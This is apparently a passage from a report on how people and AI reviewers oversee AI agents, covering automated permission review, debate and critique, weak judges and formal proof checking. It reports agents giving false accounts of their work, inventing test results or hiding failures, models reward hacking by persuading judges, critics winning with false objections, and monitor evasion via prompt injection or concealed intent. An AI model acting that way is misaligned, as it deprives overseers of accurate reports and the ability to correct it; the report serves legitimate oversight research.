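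Automated review reduces the number of requests to the user the most. In a sample of 10,000 Codex actions at OpenAI, 9,280 stayed within the agent's limits and 720 needed permission to go beyond them. Under the old system, the user would have answered all 720 requests. Instead, a second AI agent reviewed them, approving 713 and refusing seven. After four of the refusals the first agent found a safer method, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. In an hour, a person could spend five seconds on each of 720 requests or 20 minutes on each of three.

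The user never sees a dangerous action that an automated reviewer wrongly approves. OpenAI's reviewer caught 90.3% of constructed cases in which an agent went beyond its task in a harmful way. An early version of Anthropic's missed 17% of real cases of this kind, but the sample was only 52 cases, so the true figure could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the software had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" some proposed changes has not necessarily agreed to overwrite a shared history. People make the same mistake when they treat approval of a goal as approval of every way to reach it.

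Evidence from real use is weaker but favors automated review. In Anthropic's comparison of sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026, severe harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automated review. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and an AI model graded the harm.

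Automated review also has limits that detecting more known cases would not remove. Willison, a software developer, accepts that it is better than constant requests for approval, but he worries most about prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions to the agent in a web page or file it reads. An attacker can keep trying new wordings until one works. Trębacz and colleagues add that their reviewer does not protect against a model that strategically hides its intentions, which could make a harmful request look harmless or act within limits where the reviewer never looks.

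Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This is sensible only if they have better conditions for review than the testers had. Someone who has already answered 50 prompts that day, and sees only the text of the next one, is unlikely to review it with the care that the advice depends on.

Interruption works best as a supplement to the other methods. The shop's owner could stop an agent that was visibly stuck or editing the wrong page. But emptying a database may take less than a second, so the system has to wait for permission before taking actions that are fast and irreversible.

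For ordinary coding, the strongest arrangement is to limit what the agent can reach, hold its changes until someone has seen their effects, and have software screen the remaining requests. People can then spend their time on the plan, the final changes and the few irreversible actions. No published trial appears to have tested these measures together, so an organisation that adopts them would need to measure how many wrong actions get through.

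### What carries over from targeting

The text of a command is like the list of signs in a target file. An approver who checks only that it looks normal will miss the cases that matter. Both approvers need evidence about the fact itself, such as what the script will do or where the man works. Volume also affects both kinds of approval in the same way, and both carry the risk that a user whose name is on the approval will be blamed for settings that someone else chose.

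The most important difference from military strikes is that many agent actions are reversible. A developer can restore a deleted file from a backup, but reviewing a target after a strike cannot undo the harm. This justifies letting an agent change files before a person reviews the changes, which would be indefensible for strikes. But a payment, an email to customers or an action that exposes a password is final in much the same way as a strike, though usually much less harmful, and a person should check it beforehand.

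Delaying an agent's action also tends to do less harm than delaying a military decision. A commander may have minutes before a rocket launcher fires, but a request to delete a database can usually wait until morning. People use agents to save time, so waiting defeats some of the purpose, but an organisation can seldom argue that it had to approve requests quickly. If its users have five seconds for each request, that is because of how it set up the agent.

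Agent oversight is also much easier to test than oversight of military targeting. Inserting false targets into a real campaign is too dangerous, but Anthropic could show a dangerous command to 1,053 people because it changed only the text of the permission prompt, not the command that would run. An organisation can also copy a whole project, replay an old session and see whether its reviewers catch a planted error. Companies that rely on permission prompts can measure their users' detection rate at modest cost, so they have less excuse than an army for not knowing it.

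### When the agent writes the account

Agents are harder to supervise than targeting software in one respect, because an agent both does the work and writes the description of it, which may be all a busy user reads. Software that proposes a target usually draws on intercepted calls, images and records that exist independently of the software.

An agent's description of its actions can be wrong. In the one pizza order that failed in the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, the participant read and believed a log listing three items added to the basket, but the browser showed only two. Among the reports of file damage that record how the agent responded, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% of cases and gave a false account in 11%, for example by inventing test results.

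An account can also mislead by leaving something out. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on agents whose reports concealed failures. An omission is harder for an approver to notice than a false statement, because there is no claim to check. If the shop's agent could not find the file of test payments and skipped the tests that needed it, a report that "all tests passed" would be true of the tests it ran. The owner would have no reason to ask about the others.

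Anthropic designed its automated reviewer so that it receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, which prevents a persuasive justification from influencing the decision. When the company tried including the explanations and the output of the commands, the reviewer performed worse on a set of real cases. Human approvers, by contrast, often see a fluent summary first, with the commands collapsed beneath it.

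People need some explanation, since few could follow hundreds of bare commands, but they also need a record that the agent did not write. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) tests whether monitoring software can find important choices that an agent never mentioned to its user and point to the evidence for them. The systems the agent acts on can provide simpler records. A file system can list the files that changed, a test program can count the tests it skipped, and a database can report its name and how many orders a script would delete. If the third prompt in the shop had shown "live database, 8,412 orders" next to the request to run the tests, the owner would have needed only a few seconds to refuse.

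## Overseeing AI work that a person cannot check unaided

A user can judge a single command in seconds if the prompt shows the right facts. Agents now also produce a full day's work, which takes much longer to judge. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) at the evaluation nonprofit METR proposed rating AI systems by their time horizon, the time people typically take for tasks that the system completes half the time. By definition, a model fails half the tasks at its time horizon, so someone has to identify the failures. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that public models are quickly getting better at tasks relevant to AI research, and that their abilities are becoming harder to measure.

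Some results also require expertise the reviewer lacks. A manager who asks an agent for a mathematical proof may be unable to follow it, however much time they have. The term "scalable oversight" refers to methods that let people supervise AI work too large or difficult for them to check directly.

### How many reviewers an agent team needs

Suppose checking a piece of work takes a tenth of the time a skilled person would need to produce it. If a team of agents produces 30 person-days of work a day, checking it takes three person-days, so the organisation needs three full-time reviewers, or four if it keeps their load at 80% to avoid long queues.

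The number of reviewers needed depends heavily on how long a check takes relative to the work itself. If a check takes half as long as the work, as it might when a reviewer has to reconstruct an analysis, the same team needs 15 reviewers. Reviewers also have to check rejected work again when it is resubmitted. If half the submissions are wrong and the reviewers catch all of them, three reviewers clear only 15 person-days of good work a day.

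Most employers would benefit if a person could check AI work in a tenth of the time needed to do it, but reviewers can check that quickly only when they understand the work. Someone new to the subject may need longer to check it than an expert would need to do it. Scalable oversight is an attempt to reduce the time needed for checking relative to doing the work, or to make checking possible at all.

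### Splitting the work and looking for faults

Suppose AI agents rewrite a company's billing program, a job that would take a programmer three days. A reviewer can check the work by splitting it into parts small enough for a person to judge, such as discounts, tax and invoice layout. The reviewer checks each part against its requirements, then checks that the parts work together.

Two proposals from 2018 use AI to help people oversee work they cannot check unaided. In iterated amplification, by Christiano and colleagues, a person breaks a hard question into easier ones for AI assistants to answer, and the combined answers help train a better assistant. In recursive reward modelling, by Leike and colleagues, people use AI systems they have already trained to help them evaluate work on the next, harder task.

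Splitting work into parts for review can hide errors in how the parts fit together. If three items each carry 0.4 cents of tax, a program that rounds the tax on each item charges nothing, while one that rounds the total charges one cent. Either method may look correct to a reviewer who sees only one part, but the invoice will not add up if different parts use different methods. The company could catch this by running last year's invoices through the old and new programs and comparing the totals.

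An AI system can also check each step of the work. According to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), the evidence for this method comes mainly from mathematics and programming, where a single step often has a checkable answer. Open-ended work often lacks such answers, and the survey says it is too early to rank the main oversight methods for agents in everyday use.

Another approach is to have a second AI criticise the work. The critic gives evidence for each fault it reports, such as an invoice on which the new program charges the wrong amount. The person can then test that invoice without reading the whole program. This can save a great deal of time because confirming a fault is usually much easier than finding it. But critics sometimes invent faults, and a critic that reports nothing may have missed something. Saunders and colleagues also found in 2022 that larger models were better critics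 but produced work that was harder to criticise.

A person may struggle to confirm even a well-argued criticism. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed AI reviews of papers from Nature-family journals. Some were impressed that the software had examined the papers' code, and one commented that a human reviewer would not have opened it. Another thought a criticism seemed correct but could not be certain without having read all the code. One scientist used Claude Code, a different company's product, to check a criticism by GPT-5.2. This is a sensible way to get a second opinion, but unless the scientist also examined the evidence, they were still relying on one AI to judge another.

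### Debate in front of a human judge

In debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question and reply to each other's arguments. A person who may be unable to answer the question alone then decides which side is right. The method depends on the assumption that it is harder to tell a convincing lie than to refute one.

*The Oversight Game* (2025) summarises a mathematical argument for debate. If both sides argued perfectly, a judge who can do only fairly quick calculations could settle any question in a class called PSPACE. This class contains problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if solving them takes an impractically long time. The judge could do this because the debaters narrow the dispute until there is only one small point to check. Real debaters do not argue perfectly, though, and a dishonest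 one might build an argument so long that nobody can find the flaw.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate on questions that the researchers could answer and most participants could not. They wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated, one defending each statement, in three turns of up to 100 words each. Participants chose a statement before and after reading the debate.

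In a comparison condition called consultancy, participants could question a single AI that argued for one statement, which could be true or false. The experiments involved 507 people. Carro and colleagues also used other AI models as judges.

| Judge and method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People advised by one AI | 51% | 49% |
| People who read a debate | 41% | 58% |
| Groups who read a debate and voted | 43% | 63% |
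| Groups whose votes counted for more if they were confident | 46% | 65% |
| GPT-5.2 after a debate | 85% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 after a debate | 85% | 79% |

The improvement among people who read a debate was statistically significant, but they started below the 50% expected from guessing, so some of the rise may be recovery from an unusually poor start. The percentages are consistent with about 92 people in the debate condition and 80 in the consultancy condition. With groups of that size, a nine-point difference in final scores could easily be due to chance. The experiment is therefore better evidence that debate can correct people's beliefs than that it leaves them more accurate than a single adviser would.

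An accuracy of 58% is also low for an approver. If 10% of an agent's claims are wrong and a judge is right 58% of the time about both true and false claims, the judge would reject 42% of the correct claims. The error rate among the approved claims would fall only to about 7.5%.

Judges' confidence gave some indication of which verdicts to trust. In a pooled sample that included people who later discussed the debate in groups, accuracy was 61% overall and 75% among judges who reported a confidence of at least 85 out of 100. Only 28% of verdicts were that confident. An organisation could accept confident verdicts on minor matters and send the rest to an expert, but it could not safely approve anything dangerous this way, because a quarter of the confident verdicts were wrong.

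Voting gave the highest accuracy, while discussion after the debate added almost nothing. An organisation that wants several people to judge a case should probably collect their verdicts before they talk to each other. With three judges per case, it must also pay for three times as many hours.

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tests a cooperative method in which AI systems reduce their disagreement to simpler points that a weaker judge can verify. For example, two systems that disagree about a billing program might trace the dispute to one invoice and a clause in a customer's contract. A person who cannot read code could then settle the dispute by reading the clause.

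### Weaker AI systems as judges

Human judges are too slow to evaluate every answer while a company trains a model, so companies also use AI judges. In the future, the judge may often be older and weaker than the model it evaluates. Burns and colleagues studied a related idea, weak-to-strong generalisation, in 2023. They trained strong models on answers from weaker ones and found that the strong models could outperform the models that supervised them. Researchers hope that a strong model will learn what its supervisor intended without copying the supervisor's mistakes.

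Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested when a critic helps a weaker model judge a stronger model's work. The stronger model proposed solutions to programming problems or visual puzzles, a critic agreed or disagreed with each solution, and the weaker model judged whether it was right. The researchers compared this with a setup in which the judge heard only from the stronger model.

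The critic helped in three of the five pairs of models tested. In those pairs, judges accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected correct ones about as often as before. In one of these pairs, the judge could solve only 12.5% of the puzzles by itself, while the stronger model solved 62.5%, so a judge can be useful without being able to do the work itself.

The critic made no measurable difference in the other two pairs. It was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judges checked less once they had a critic's opinion to read, summarising it as testimony much as a tired human approver might. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, but an organisation can test both conditions in advance by measuring whether its critic is better than its judge at spotting wrong answers and whether the judge verifies the critic's claims.

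A single critique gave nearly all the benefit of a full debate, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. A single critique is therefore more practical for an approver with little time.

These methods may still fail when the supervised system is much more capable than its supervisor. A 2025 study by Engels and colleagues, cited by Elasky and colleagues, tested oversight in four games, including debate and a search for hidden flaws in code. Debate did best for a given gap in ability, but in every game oversight succeeded less often as the supervised system became stronger.

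A weak judge can also damage the model it trains. If a company rewards a model whenever the judge accepts its answer, the model may learn to persuade the judge instead of getting the answer right, which researchers call reward hacking. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. In one version, the judge saw only the solution, while in the other, the model also acted as a critic and received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution.

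Without the critic, the judge's approval kept rising while the model's real accuracy fell. With the critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without it, and then stayed near its peak for much longer. Training with an answer key reached 77.3%. The stability matters more than the small gain in peak accuracy, because a company without an answer key would not know when to stop training.

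Kenton and colleagues had to limit the critiques' length to get this result. In early trials without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. A limit of up to 150 words solved this but left less room for careful explanation. They cite a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues in which the critic learned to win with false objections. In both cases the researchers could detect the problem because they knew the correct answers, which a company supervising open-ended work would not know.

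### When a person approves on an AI reviewer's advice

An approver in an ordinary company is more likely to approve one AI's work after another AI reports that it looks sound than to stage a debate. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that deciding whether to accept a single model's answer has the same structure as consultancy, the condition in which Carro and colleagues found no improvement.

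*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* bases its guarantees on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. If these rates are 20% and 10%, at most 30% of false claims survive one check, and at most 2.7% survive three checks if their failures are independent.

If the person always follows the AI reviewer's advice, the two together detect errors at the same rate as the AI alone, so the person's approval of each piece of work adds nothing, even if the AI is excellent. The person can still oversee the process by choosing the reviewer, measuring its errors, deciding which work it may approve and withdrawing it if it performs badly. This is a form of setting limits in advance rather than human review of each piece.

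Whether this kind of oversight works depends on what the person knows about the reviewer's mistakes. It is hardest when the reviewer shares the agent's blind spots. Suppose the billing program calculates tax before applying discounts, but an unusual contract makes that order wrong for one group of customers. If neither the agent nor the AI reviewer has seen the contract, both may find the usual order reasonable.

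*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) reports small experiments with this kind of error, each using five short programs with one planted bug apiece. Claude found all five textbook bugs, such as a mistake in the leap-year rule, in every run. When the bugs depended on specialised knowledge the reviewers lacked, detection ranged from 0% to 100% across programs and models. Using models from different companies can therefore help, but someone may still have to supply the missing requirement.

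Adding reviewers does not help catch errors caused by a misunderstanding they all share. Suppose an AI reviewer checks 1,000 pieces of work, of which 100 are wrong. In 30 of those, the error comes from misreading a contract, and the reviewer misreads it the same way. If the reviewer catches none of these 30 and 90% of the other 70, it catches 63 errors. More reviewers with the same misunderstanding could raise this to 70 at most. A person who approves the work on their advice does not oversee the remaining 30 errors, but might catch them by checking the work against the contract.

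Blind spots can also distort measurements of how well a reviewer performs. In *More Effort or a Different Model?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) studied how AI reviewers handle code changes that look right but are wrong. They disclose that Claude Opus 5.5, one of the models under test, drafted the reference behaviours for one of their research questions. Another Claude model checked these behaviours, and both models classified the reviews. No person checked the classifications. Each author did check the labels on 30 of the 90 code changes. But if the Claude models misunderstood a change in the same way, both the reference behaviours and the reviews could contain that mistake.

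An approver is in a much better position when the reviewer's error rate has been measured independently. Suppose specialists who did not use the reviewer's model prepare 200 wrong pieces of work, and the reviewer catches 180. Its detection rate is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 85% to 93%. If it also wrongly refuses 5% of correct work, and 10% of all work is wrong, about 1.2% of the work it passes will be wrong.

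The organisation can now reduce its reviewers' load without giving up human checks. If the agents finish 30 day-long tasks a day, the AI reviewer flags about four of them. People check those and a random tenth of the rest, which comes to six or seven tasks. At a tenth of a day per check, this takes about 0.7 person-days, compared with three for checking all 30.

The random checks are too few to reveal quickly that the AI reviewer has become worse. If the reviewer catches 90% of errors, people would find one it missed about every 33 working days. If an update cut that rate to 50%, they would find one about every seven. Several weeks could pass before anyone was sure of the change, and in that time an average of 1.5 wrong pieces of work would get through each day instead of 0.3. Regularly testing the reviewer with inserted errors would expose the drop much sooner. *How AI systems are becoming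 harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that several properties that make frontier models possible to monitor are weakening, which is another reason to repeat the tests with each new agent.

### A proof of 17 million lines

People can rely much more confidently on a reviewer that applies fixed rules and whose checks anyone can repeat. An example is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with Claude and published it on 20 November 2026. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. At ten seconds a line, a person would need about 47,000 hours to read it, or nearly 24 years of full-time work.

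A day later, the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof is correct. The community had confirmed that the formal statement of the hypothesis is right, that the code compiles, that it proves exactly that statement, and that every step is valid. Computers did nearly all the work on the last three checks. Dozens of people compiled the code, two independent tools compared the theorem with the statement, and several proof checkers accepted the proof.

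Unlike an AI reviewer, a proof checker accepts a step only if it follows from earlier ones under the rules of logic, so a persuasive explanation or a famous author makes no difference. It also does not share Claude's misunderstandings. A checker could contain a bug, but different people have written several checkers in different programming languages, and two come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof.

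AI also helped run some of these checks. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, and Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, both used Claude Code. The result still does not depend on trusting Claude, because Rubinstein published the scripts and anyone with enough computing power can repeat the checks.

People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, as a treemap* shows that two of the 175,187 files contain the whole claim, while the rest support it. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* explains what each clause in the twenty or so lines of the statement excludes.

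The Riemann hypothesis says that the zeros of the zeta function, the points where its value is zero, all have a real part of ½, apart from the "trivial" zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Alpöge also proved a general version for related functions called Dirichlet L-functions. That version covers zeros whose real part is strictly between 0 and 1. Without the word "strictly" it would be false, because some of these functions also have zeros whose real part is exactly 0.

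A statement that is too weak would be more dangerous, because a computer could accept its proof. For example, someone could write a theorem that covers only zeros whose real part is already known to be ½. Its proof would pass every mechanical check but would do nothing to establish the Riemann hypothesis. Only someone who read the statement and understood the mathematics would notice the problem.

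The statement about the zeta function was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts in Lean and number theory had examined it carefully. Alpöge's release supplied its own statements for the general version, so readers could not rely on Mathlib in the same way. Rubinstein therefore published those statements with an explanation of why they express the intended result.

A person who approves the proof on this basis is exercising meaningful oversight, because they would reject it if the statement were wrong and the proof checkers would reject it if a step were invalid. They do not need to understand how the proof works to know that the theorem is true, though mathematicians will need to understand it to use its new ideas. Few people could yet understand the proof, and Rubinstein's guide to it, an unfinished draft of 265 pages, still leaves thirteen numbered hypotheses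 without a full proof in ordinary mathematical terms.

Companies can apply part of this method to ordinary work. The billing company could write down that every invoice total must equal the sum of its items, and that tax and discounts must follow the order in the customer's contract. Software could then test the new program against these rules on millions of invoices. A person would still have to judge whether the rules were complete, since a program can satisfy all of them and still violate one that nobody wrote down.

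For other work, nobody can write such a list. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models in METR's latest tests had to design new ways of evaluating AI, and METR's staff did not consider any of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, which is a reason to doubt that they could replace human reviewers of such work. Until an AI reviewer has shown that it can judge this work reliably, an organisation has to limit its agents' output to what qualified people have time to examine.
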